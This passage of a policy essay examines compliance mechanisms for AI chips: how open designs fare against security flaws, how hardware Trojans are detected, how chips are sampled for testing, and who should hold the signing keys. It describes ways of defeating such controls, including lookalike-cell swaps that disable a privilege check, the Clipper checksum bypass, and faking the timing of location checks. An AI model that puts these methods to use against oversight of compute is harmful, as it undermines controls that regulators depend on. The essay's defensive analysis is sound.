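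Attackers' motivation also varies. In the early 1990s, Sky Television encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and German students who could no longer get it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Similarly, a company that wants to use its chips in a forbidden way has a reason to attack the compliance mechanism. It will test the mechanism thoroughly, whether or not the design is public, and will not report what it finds.

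Vendors also differ in how willing they are to repair flaws. Anderson's team often found that makers of security products kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. The team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing an attack, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing over which department was to blame. An open design makes it easier for outsiders to prove that a flaw is real and propose a fix, but the holder of the signing key still decides whether the chip will accept it.

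Large systems favour the attacker, and openness hardly changes this. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on its own. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find any one of them. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1%, and so will almost certainly have missed the one the attacker found. If publication attracted a hundred times as much testing, about 90% of the flaws would still be there. Having fewer flaws to begin with would help more. This is a reason to put a compliance mechanism in a small, separate root of trust rather than in a GPU's main firmware, regardless of who is allowed to read the design.

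The model also does not cover flaws added deliberately. If a vendor hid a backdoor in its firmware, its own testers would have no reason to report it, however many hours they spent testing. A foreign owner who fears this needs to see the design or trust somebody who has seen it. Publication is valuable to that owner even if it does not reduce accidental flaws.

### Four well-known failures

Closed security chips and open software have both had serious flaws that went unnoticed.

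| Flaw | Type of design | Who found it | How long it went unseen | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Closed, certified chips | University and company researchers | At least 5 years | Software updates for some devices, replacement for others |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Closed, certified chips | Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company | 14 years | New products fixed; YubiKeys already sold stay vulnerable |
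| Heartbleed (2014) | Open software | Neel Mehta of Google, then the company Codenomicon | 2 years after release | Software update within days for most large sites |
| xz backdoor (2024) | Open software | Andres Freund, a software developer | About 5 weeks after release | Return to an earlier version |

ROCA was a flaw in how security chips from the German company Infineon generated keys for RSA, a widely used signature and encryption system. According to *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), anyone with a chip's public key could calculate the private one, at a cost of at most about $40,000 for the common 2,048-bit length. The researchers found the flaw in January 2017 from statistical patterns in a large collection of smart-card keys, without reverse-engineering the chip or its software. Secrecy did not stop outsiders from finding the flaw, but they had to infer from the chips' output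 what a cryptographer might have seen in the code.

The flaw affected at least a billion chips, including those in 800,000 Estonian identity cards, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Infineon had known about the flaw since February 2017, but the authority didn't learn of it until 30 August, when it heard from the researchers. Some of the delay was intentional, because the researchers had agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Even so, the authority concluded that the channels it had relied on, including notification by vendors, had failed. Estonia then repaired its cards remotely. It could do this because it had built an update system and the cards' firmware contained more than one cryptographic library.

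Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found a flaw in another part of Infineon's library, which the company's chips use to sign messages. An attacker with specialised equipment and a few minutes' physical access could use the flaw to extract a private key. It had gone undetected through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Roche had to work out how the closed library behaved, and he had considered the project finished before returning to it in early 2024. Secrecy therefore probably delayed an honest researcher, who then reported the flaw. Nobody knows whether someone else had found it earlier.

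The YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, used one of the affected chips. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) warns that an attacker who recovered a YubiKey's attestation key could create a fraudulent device that passed as genuine. An equivalent flaw in an AI chip would let the chip's owner fake location replies, as described in section 1.

Academic researchers have also recently defeated the attestation hardware in server processors from several major vendors.

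Open software has had serious security failures too. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that protects web traffic, and it let outsiders read private data from a server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that it affected 24–55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular. The mistake was simple, a failure to check that a message was as long as its sender claimed. Anyone could have read the code from its release in March 2012, but apparently nobody reported the problem until March 2014. Then Google and Codenomicon found it independently within two weeks of each other. Both finders were paid to do security work, which suggests that paid review matters more than the number of people who are free to look.

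Operators who were paying attention fixed their sites quickly. Within a day of the announcement, all but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe. But almost two months later, 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues examined network records and found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but they saw the first attempts less than 24 hours after it.

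In the xz case, an attacker exploited the project's openness. xz is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer, then released versions with a hidden backdoor. Freund (2024), who wrote that he was not a security researcher, describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* how he found it after noticing that remote logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The damage was small, in large part through luck, because most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the new versions except in pre-release software.

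Reading the public source would not have been enough to catch this backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was disguised as test files, but another essential part was only in the packages users downloaded, so the repository looked normal. A published chip design has the same weakness if the factory receives different files from the ones reviewers read.

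The two flaws in closed chips lasted much longer than the two in open software. This is weak evidence that openness speeds up discovery, because these are famous cases, not a random sample. Finding EUCLEAK requires laboratory equipment, as it would on an open chip, and Freund caught the xz backdoor by its effect on speed. Anderson suggested a better test, which is to compare how the open and closed versions of the same code improve after they split. No such comparison appears to exist for security chips. The four cases do show that certification doesn't guarantee a closed chip is safe, and that published code isn't safe just because anyone can read it.

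### Why chips are different

Anderson's model assumes that somebody fixes each flaw when it is found. Engineers can often do this for firmware, but not for a chip's circuits or the permanent program that starts secure boot.

Suppose again that a vendor's staff have tested a design for 10,000 hours, but that the vendor publishes it only after selling a million chips. Outsiders may then spend 90,000 hours on it, but if the flaws they find are in permanent parts, their work makes only the next generation of chips safer. An attacker who can now read the design needs 1,000 hours instead of 10,000 to find a new flaw in the chips already sold, and can use the flaws that researchers have announced without doing any work.

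Publishing a design is therefore far more useful before manufacture than after it. OpenTitan's long development in public gave outsiders time to report flaws while engineers could still correct the circuits. A vendor that published the design of a GPU already in data centres would take on most of the risk and get much less of the benefit. This is a reasonable argument against forcing Nvidia to publish everything about Hopper and Blackwell, but it doesn't apply to a root of trust that is still being designed.

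Designers can also put less of the mechanism in permanent parts, but the mechanism then depends more on whoever signs the updates. Yubico chose not to allow updates on its keys, arguing that updates can introduce new vulnerabilities. Its customers don't have to worry about a malicious update, but keys with the EUCLEAK flaw can't be fixed. Yubico rated the risk as moderate and offered no replacement programme, since an attacker first has to get hold of somebody's key. With an AI chip, the attacker may be the owner, who already has the chip.

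The other difference is that many programmers can read OpenSSL's code, but far fewer can read a chip's logic and also understand how its circuits leak information or fail under attack. The tools for simulating a design are often expensive, too. Companies that use OpenTitan and Caliptra may pay for reviews themselves, but whoever funded a flexHEG would have to budget for reviewers as well as engineers.

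AI tools could reduce this shortage, since they can read an entire published design at any time. They can also help attackers analyse closed firmware, which would bring λ closer to 1 and reduce what a vendor gains by keeping its source secret.

### Formal verification

Formal verification can make finding flaws depend less on reviewers' luck. Engineers write a precise specification of what a design must do, then use software to prove that the design follows it for every possible input, whereas testing can try only some inputs. Large chip companies have verified closed designs this way for decades, but outsiders have to trust the vendor's results. If the design, the specification and the proof are all public, anyone can run the proof again.

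Researchers have proved important properties of small open designs. In 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published proofs for simple security devices, including one that signs messages. The proofs run from the specification down to the circuits and show that each device's digital outputs, including their timing, reveal nothing about its secrets beyond what the specification allows. One version used a processor based on Ibex, the open core inside OpenTitan. In 2025, researchers from Oxford and their partners proved that a variant of Ibex with extra memory protection always exchanges with memory exactly the data that its official specification requires.

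These results cover the kind of component that a root of trust needs, but no public proof appears to cover a complete commercial root of trust, and a whole GPU is far larger. The proofs also apply only to the chip's logic design, so they don't rule out manufacturing errors or leaks through electromagnetic signals like those Roche measured.

A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. Formal methods could have caught Heartbleed by showing that the server might read beyond the end of a message. ROCA would have been easier to miss. Infineon's chips produced working RSA keys, and a proof that they always did so would have been correct. To exclude the flaw, the specification would also have had to require the chip to choose its primes from a large enough range, with no pattern that an attacker could exploit.

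## How can anyone tell that a chip matches its published design?

Even if engineers have proved the published files correct, someone could defeat a compliance mechanism by altering the chip on its way to the customer. A hardware Trojan is a hidden change that makes a chip differ from its approved design. It might let the owner skip a licence check or let an outsider shut the chip down, and no firmware update can remove it.

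### From code to customer

Somebody could interfere at any stage between a chip's logic code and its delivery to the customer. Software translates the code into a netlist, a list of small circuits called cells and the connections between them, and then arranges the cells into a layout. A mask maker turns the layout into masks, the stencils that the factory uses to print each layer. The factory produces the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, which is then packaged and shipped to the customer.

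| Stage | Possible change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Logic code | Someone disguises a backdoor as an ordinary function | Anyone, if the vendor publishes the code |
| Netlist | Design software or a licensed circuit block adds or changes cells | Anyone with both the code and the netlist, usually only the vendor |
| Layout | Someone swaps cells or fills empty space before the file reaches the factory | The vendor, if it checks the file that the factory received |
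| Masks | An employee edits the pattern | Factory staff, or a laboratory that compares a finished chip with the layout |
| Finished die | The factory changes the chemical treatment of some transistors | Perhaps nobody outside the factory |
| Package | A different or additional die goes inside | Anyone who X-rays or opens the package |
| Delivery | Someone substitutes another chip or tampers with the server | The customer, if the seals or the chip's identity fail a check |

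Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) tried to rank these dangers in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They gave a score of 10 to a plot that includes the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines circuit blocks from different suppliers. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never hit, whereas a manufacturer has to add circuits, which are easier to spot. The scores are judgements, and only their order is meaningful. If the order is right, publishing the logic helps most at the design stage, where the threat is greatest, but does little about the later stages.

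### Why nobody can hash a chip

Users of open software can rely on experts to read the code, because a computer can check a hash just before running its copy to confirm that it matches what the experts read. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, argues in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* (bunnie studios) that hardware has no equivalent check. He had helped build an open-source laptop and, in an earlier job, had edited chip masks after the design was supposedly finished. He concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning that he had no inherent reason to trust either.

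His argument starts from the fact that a full check normally destroys the chip, because a laboratory has to strip it down and photograph it with an electron microscope. One X-ray technique can show the transistors without damage, but it needs a light source the size of a building, such as the Swiss Light Source. The owner therefore has to send the chip away and trust everyone who handles it on the way back. This always leaves a gap between checking the chip and using it, whereas software users can check a program almost immediately before running it. Attestation doesn't close the gap, because a malicious chip could falsify the hash it reports.

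The comparison with closed hardware goes too far. bunnie Huang's own talk, *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, calls openness necessary because it lets people agree on what the designer intended, though "far from sufficient". The talk also concerns one person who wants to be certain about one device. A regulator responsible for 100,000 chips doesn't need that certainty about each one. It needs to know how many chips somebody could have altered without being caught, and it can destroy a few to find out.

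### Comparing chips with their layouts

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this kind of inspection in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They assumed that the original layout was trustworthy and looked for changes made in the factory or in transit. One of them, Thorben Moos, had designed four chips and had them manufactured. The team couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, in ten places per chip. In four places he replaced a working cell in the file with filler, so that the cell on the chip looked like a factory's addition. In the other six, he changed the type of cell in the file so that it no longer matched the chip.

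The rest of the team did not know where to look. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer of circuits with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with others that had the same label. Puschner and colleagues reported these results for the four process generations, which the industry names in nanometres (nm):

| Process | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
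|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

About 500 false alarms among 3.4 million cells is few enough for people to check by eye. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. A single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on that chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The team hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would solve the problem.

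Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) later reexamined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, comparing the positions of vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Their method found every planted change, including the three that the first team had missed. But the first team had chosen its replacement cells at random, and a competent attacker would choose cells that look alike. In the 28 nm cell library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different jobs but have the same pattern of dots. Most of the close matches were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it.

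They then showed what an attacker could do with such a pair. OpenTitan's Ibex core checks whether a program has permission to use protected functions. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm layout of Ibex made this check always pass, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They made the swap only in design files and never manufactured the chip. Sharper images would not fix the problem, because the cells are too similar.

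Designers can, however, defend against this by avoiding the nine cell types involved. Doing so increased the area of the 28 nm design by only 0.013%. The attacker could still use those cells, but nothing in the design would closely resemble them. Designers have to exclude the cells before manufacture, so this defence can't help with chips already in use.

TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell AI GPUs on processes from its 5 nm family, about five generations after 28 nm, and no public study appears to have repeated the experiment at that scale. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, although they base this on a single 28 nm library. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest that used a 7 nm process but tested layouts before manufacture. Twenty-three designers in four teams tried to leave no opening for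 a Trojan, but even their highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that three attackers could exploit.

Chip size is another obstacle. Imaging the 28 nm chip, which covered slightly less than one square millimetre, took 36 hours. An H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need about three and a half years, and the H100's finer features would probably slow it down further. Faster microscopes exist, and machine learning may improve the comparison of images with the design. But training the models requires images of many chips, which *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes as hard for any single organisation to collect.

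The method also sees only the lowest layer. It would miss a Trojan that an attacker made entirely by rerouting the wires above.

### How many chips to test

Suppose that 1% of a large stock of chips contain a Trojan, and that the laboratory recognises an altered chip whenever it sees one. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that *n* tests all miss the Trojan is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip, the inspector needs

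0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 299.

About 300 tests are therefore enough, whether the stock is 100,000 chips or a million.

Now suppose that a shipment of 10,000 chips contains only ten altered ones. If the inspector tests *n* of them, each altered chip has a chance of about 1 − *n*/10,000 of escaping, and all ten escape with a probability of about

(1 − *n*/10,000)¹⁰.

This falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 2,600, which means destroying more than a quarter of the shipment. At $30,000 per GPU, the 300 tests in the first case would destroy $9 million of hardware, and 2,600 tests would destroy $78 million.

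*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing one finished device in 1,000, and calculates that this would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. By the same formula, the chance would be about 95% for 3,000 altered devices but only 1% for ten. The paper also proposes putting observers in the factory and having someone other than the manufacturer test every flexHEG's guarantee processor.

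Sampling works best against a change to the masks, because every chip printed from an altered mask has the same Trojan, and a good test of any one of them could expose it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors check a small number of randomly selected chips. This would work well against altered masks but would be unlikely to catch a few substituted chips.

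Inspecting a sample of chips works better when an attacker needs many altered ones. Someone who wants to train a large model in secret needs thousands, so a sensible sample would probably catch at least one. Stealing a powerful model might take only one altered chip, which sampling will almost certainly miss.

These figures also depend on the test catching every altered chip it examines. If the laboratory recognised an altered chip only 70% of the time, it would need about 430 tests instead of 300. If the Trojan looked exactly like the approved design, no number of tests would be enough. An attacker can make such a Trojan with lookalike cells, or by changing a transistor's doping, the traces of other elements that control how it conducts. Special microscopy can reveal some doping changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that examining a whole die this way would be costly.

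A picture of the circuits also can't show whether somebody in the factory copied the device keys. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* is optimistic about verifiable chips but treats the trustworthiness of built-in keys as a separate question. bunnie Huang proposes that users inspect the device, have it generate new keys and then seal it. With a compliance mechanism, the user may be the adversary, so the verifier would have to supervise this process.

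### Making a chip easier to check

The inspecting side should choose the samples, and only after the chips are ready to ship. If the vendor knew which chips would go to the laboratory, it could make sure that those matched the published design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also proposes randomising which laboratory tests each chip and which customer receives it, so that an attacker who got an altered batch through the factory could not arrange to buy it.

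Random selection doesn't prevent someone from swapping a good chip for a bad one on its way to the customer. The same proposal would address this with tamper-evident packaging. Better records would also help, and at a 2025 workshop described by NIST (2026), chip companies made tracing chips through the supply chain their top goal.

A more fundamental remedy is to move the compliance mechanism to a small, separate chip made with an older process. Caliptra has 1.6 million logic gates, which makes it roughly the size of the 28 nm chip that Puschner's team imaged in a day and a half, although this compares gates with cells, which aren't quite the same unit, and leaves out Caliptra's memory. A laboratory could destroy hundreds of such chips to inspect them without destroying any GPUs. Separation also has a commercial advantage, because tightening security inside an AI chip may mean delaying or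 changing the whole product, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). However, verifying the separate chip doesn't verify the GPU beside it, which could still send it false readings.

Inspectors can also examine some chips without destroying them. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuitry through the back of the chip while it is on its circuit board. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (bunnie Huang, 2023) describes how to do this with inexpensive equipment. The camera can't resolve individual logic cells, but it can show blocks of memory and other large structures. Huang proposes combining the images with a self-test that a Trojan could fake only by adding enough circuitry to be visible. Swapping one logic cell for another adds nothing visible, so only the self-test could catch it.

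*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunnie studios, 2026) used infrared images to check the Baochip-1x, a mostly open security chip that TSMC makes on a 22 nm process. The images confirmed that the chip has the number of memory blocks shown in its source code, which rules out a hidden block of several kilobytes but not a few dozen extra bytes. Some parts of the chip are still closed, including its USB circuitry and voltage regulators. *Baochip-1x*, also from bunnie studios, argues that these parts only carry data and do not compute on it. It also estimates that competitive, fully open chips could be more than a decade away.

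Petrie and Aarne suggest two other ways to make a factory Trojan less useful. One is to run the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner configures its circuits after manufacture. The manufacturer can't know which part of the chip will perform the sensitive work, especially if the owner randomises the arrangement. The other is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, give them the same instructions and compare the results.

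With two processors, the device would have to stop whenever they disagreed, so one bad processor could disable an expensive GPU. A third processor would let the majority overrule the bad one. An attacker would then have to corrupt two factories, but a mistake in the shared design would still affect all three processors. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding suppliers may also increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip.

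### What the buyer of a closed chip can check

A buyer of a closed chip can test whether it works, check its identity and firmware through attestation, and X-ray the package. Comparing several chips of the same model could expose one that somebody substituted during delivery, but a Trojan present in every chip would look normal. Infrared images have the same limitation, because an inspector without the design doesn't know what should be there.

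The vendor of a closed chip is better placed to check because it has the layout and can compare finished chips with it, as Puschner's team did. It also has good reason to catch a dishonest factory. But the buyer has to trust the vendor's report of the result, and the comparison would not expose a Trojan that the vendor itself had put in the layout.

Publishing only the logic, as OpenTitan and Caliptra do, doesn't help the buyer much here, because the layout is still secret. In the Bochum study, Puschner and colleagues released reduced design files. Their software needed only the type and position of each cell, because it took its reference pictures from the chip itself. A vendor could publish that kind of map for its root of trust, along with the netlist, and keep the factory's transistor designs confidential.

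## Who should hold the keys, and how much power does that give them?

A fully open mechanism can still leave one party in control. Suppose laboratory tests have confirmed that a shipment of chips matches its published design, and the firmware is public too. If the vendor holds the only signing key, it could publish and sign an update that adds the location lock described in section 1. Owners could read the new code and protest, which they couldn't do with a secret update, but they couldn't remove the lock once they had installed the update.

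### One key, one holder

Someone other than the vendor could hold the keys. Petrie and colleagues note that the power to set a flexHEG's rules could go to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

Vendors hold the keys today, which allows fast security fixes (see section 2) but makes every owner depend on the vendor's security. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired, but criminals still used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia code. Those certificates did not authorise GPU firmware, and a vendor would presumably guard its firmware signing keys more closely. But if someone stole a firmware key, the vendor could not easily replace it, because the matching public key is in each chip's permanent memory.

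A government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous technology, since voters can remove it and courts can usually review what it does. But it already has police, tax inspectors and an army, and the power to stop other people's computers would add to these. Each new administration would inherit that power, and foreign owners of the computers would have no vote in that government's elections.

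If the chip's owner holds the key, as OpenTitan allows, nobody else can impose a rule, but the owner can delete one.

An independent foundation or treaty organisation would neither sell chips nor face elections. It would still need staff, money and an office in some country, and that country's courts could order the staff to sign with the key. Moving the only key from Nvidia to a foundation would remove Nvidia's conflict of interest but still leave a single target for thieves and governments.

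### How several parties can share a key

A threshold signature needs any *t* of *n* key holders to agree. The private key can be pictured as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, three holders could be given the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find 7, but one holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three holders, the designer uses a curve with an *x*² term, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do similar arithmetic with very large whole numbers.

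In a good scheme, each holder uses its own share of the key to calculate part of a signature, and any *t* parts combine into one ordinary signature. The holders never put the key back together, and they can also create the shares jointly so that the complete key never exists anywhere. The chip still checks one signature against one public key.

In principle, Nvidia could therefore split its current signing keys among several organisations without changing any chip it has sold. But Nvidia has held those keys whole, so it could not prove that it had kept no copy. To be credible, the sharing has to start before the factory writes the public key into the chip.

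The alternative is to give the chip *n* public keys and have it count valid signatures. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on digital asset custody, points out that separate signatures also show who signed. In a compliance mechanism, an owner harmed by an update could then tell which holders had approved it. Counting also makes it easier to switch to a new signature algorithm, such as one that resists quantum computers. With the common threshold method the paper examines, the same switch requires rebuilding the whole protocol.

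### Five holders

Suppose that five organisations share control of a key, and that each has a 10% chance of being captured during the chip's working life, for example through theft, bribery or a secret government order. Suppose also that each has a 10% chance of failing to sign a legitimate update, perhaps because of a political dispute or a lost key share, and that these events are independent.

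Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker has to capture at least three holders. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. The same method gives the other figures.

| Rule | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that refusals block a legitimate update |
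|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Under a 5-of-5 rule, the chance of capture is 1 in 100,000, but a single refusal blocks an update, and the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That risk would be intolerable for an urgent security fix but might be acceptable for a new restriction, where a delay usually does less harm than an abuse.

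A chip can't distinguish fixes from restrictions, because both arrive as firmware. Setting a low threshold for fixes and a high one for restrictions would make sense, but the designers would have to separate the rules from the rest of the firmware and write them in a limited format that the chip can interpret. Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that changing a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures (see section 4) would work this way. Any change to the program itself would still need the high threshold.

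The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the holders are independent. Suppose three of the five are Nvidia, the US Commerce Department and a foundation in California. One American law or court order could compel all three. If the chance of such an order is 10%, the chance of capture under the 3-of-5 rule is also 10%, no better than with a single holder. Having even two holders under one government raises the chance of capture from 0.9% to 2.8%. Shared equipment has a similar effect, because five holders who keep their shares in the same model of security chip could all lose them to one flaw like ROCA.

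### The Clipper chip

The US government tried splitting keys with the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher that the National Security Agency had designed. Each chip had its own unit key. The government divided a copy of that key in two and gave one part to NIST and the other to an office of the Treasury. Neither part was useful alone, but investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both.

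At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit message called the "law enforcement access field". It contained the key for that call, encrypted with the unit key, along with the chip's identity number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the checksum was correct. An investigator with both parts of the unit key could decrypt the call's key and listen.

In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a way round this. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller's computer could generate random fields until one happened to pass. On the device Blaze tested, this took about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would accept the false field, but an investigator who tried to unlock it would get nonsense, so the caller could use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access. Blaze didn't need to know how Skipjack,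 the secret cipher, worked, because the flaw was in the system around it. Five outside cryptographers had examined Skipjack for the government in 1993 and found it sound.

Hardly anyone outside the government bought Clipper telephones. The government had given up on the chip by 1996 and published Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm, in 1998.

Splitting the Clipper chip's keys between NIST and the Treasury would have stopped a dishonest clerk or one agency acting alone. It offered much less protection against the government as a whole, because both agencies answered to the president. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a chip whose keys the US government held, and even Americans could download free encryption software instead. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, so a badly governed mechanism could last longer than Clipper did.

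### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, one signing key at the root of the system has allowed computers to check that the addresses they receive are genuine. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia.

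About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony to use the key. Each site has seven volunteers from many countries, all members of the internet's technical community. Each volunteer controls access to a smart card, and the device needs three cards to start, so at least three volunteers have to take part. ICANN publishes the script and streams the ceremony live. Another seven volunteers hold what is needed to recover the key from a backup, and any five of them are enough.

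This threshold controls access to the key. It is not a threshold signature, because each device still holds the complete key. The system has worked for 16 years, but with some problems. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so some of them mailed their safe-deposit box keys to ICANN and watched by video. The staff then signed nine months of material instead of the usual three. This kept the system running, but the staff temporarily held box keys that the rules were designed to keep from them.

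A compliance mechanism could copy most of this, including the public script, the recording and the separate groups for use and recovery. The decisions would be harder, because ICANN's ceremonies approve a short, predictable list of other keys months in advance. Nobody there has to judge whether a customer deserves a licence or whether an urgent patch hides a new restriction. The root key also has the same weakness as the American trio in the example above, because both its sites are in the United States, even though its volunteers come from around the world.

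### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Besides the signing key, the system has a secret device key stored in each chip. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose (see section 1) would remove the need to rely on that key.

In this method, the many processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it reached. The order of arrival differs from chip to chip. The verifier sends a seed, a number that sets which parts of the chip take part and how long each waits, so each seed produces a different race. Before a chip is sold, somebody runs the test with many seeds and stores the results. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds, checks that the reply resembles the stored result, and never uses that seed again.

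Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service, with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval extending down to 98.5%. They have not yet shown that a GPU's fingerprint survives years of use, temperature changes or air transport.

Timing is a bigger problem if the purpose is to locate the chip. Each run of the fingerprint test took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide roughly 2,900 km of distance in optical fibre. A separate, faster timing check wouldn't solve this, because a decoy in the permitted city could answer it with the stolen device key, then forward the fingerprint test to the real chip.

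Someone also has to keep the fingerprints. Anyone who has the stored results can imitate the chip, so the secret is now in a database instead of the GPU. One challenge a day for five years would use 1,825 seeds. At eight registration runs per seed, as in the test, registering each chip would take about 12 hours before sale.

Even so, the method has one advantage for shared custody. A regulator, a buyer and an auditor could each register the same chip with their own secret seeds, without needing Nvidia to certify its identity, though the vendor would still control the signing key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses physical fingerprints alongside a registry that would track each chip from factory to destruction, but notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

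### The power Nvidia already has

In 2024 and 2025, analysts commonly put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU sales at 80% or more. Its share of all AI computing is lower, because Google and Amazon use many chips of their own design. Its customers differ in how much they depend on it. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), divides Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales of $107.6 billion into two groups. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion and are building chips to replace Nvidia's. Neoclouds and leading AI laboratories bought the other $47.5 billion and, by Tunguz's account, build no competing chips.

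Neoclouds are also the companies that have to install Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia reportedly wants to know more about them than their chips' locations. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, writes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia now requires a neocloud to name its customers and state how much capacity each needs before it allocates any chips. Faisal adds that Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements. The Information's newsletter *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely watched how the company divides its chips among cloud customers.

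Nvidia has a legitimate reason to ask for the lists, since the rule on remote access makes it important to know who rents the chips. But the lists would also show Nvidia which AI companies were growing and which neocloud each one used. Nvidia invests in many of these firms. Faisal reports that it has disclosed possible purchase commitments to neoclouds of up to $32 billion, which depend partly on its approval.

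Sellers have gone further than the government asked. According to Faisal, a foreign data centre needs a licence once it supplies Chinese firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance, the measure used in US export rules (roughly 760 H100s). Nvidia demanded that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Some sellers later told neoclouds that they would supply no Nvidia chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A neocloud that rented 50 GPUs to a Chinese company could stay well below the legal limit and still lose its supplier, with nobody to appeal to.

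Even without a compliance mechanism, a company that allocates scarce chips can punish a customer by leaving it out of the next delivery. Holding the mechanism's signing key would extend that power to the chips the customer already has.

### Nvidia's promise and the off-switch

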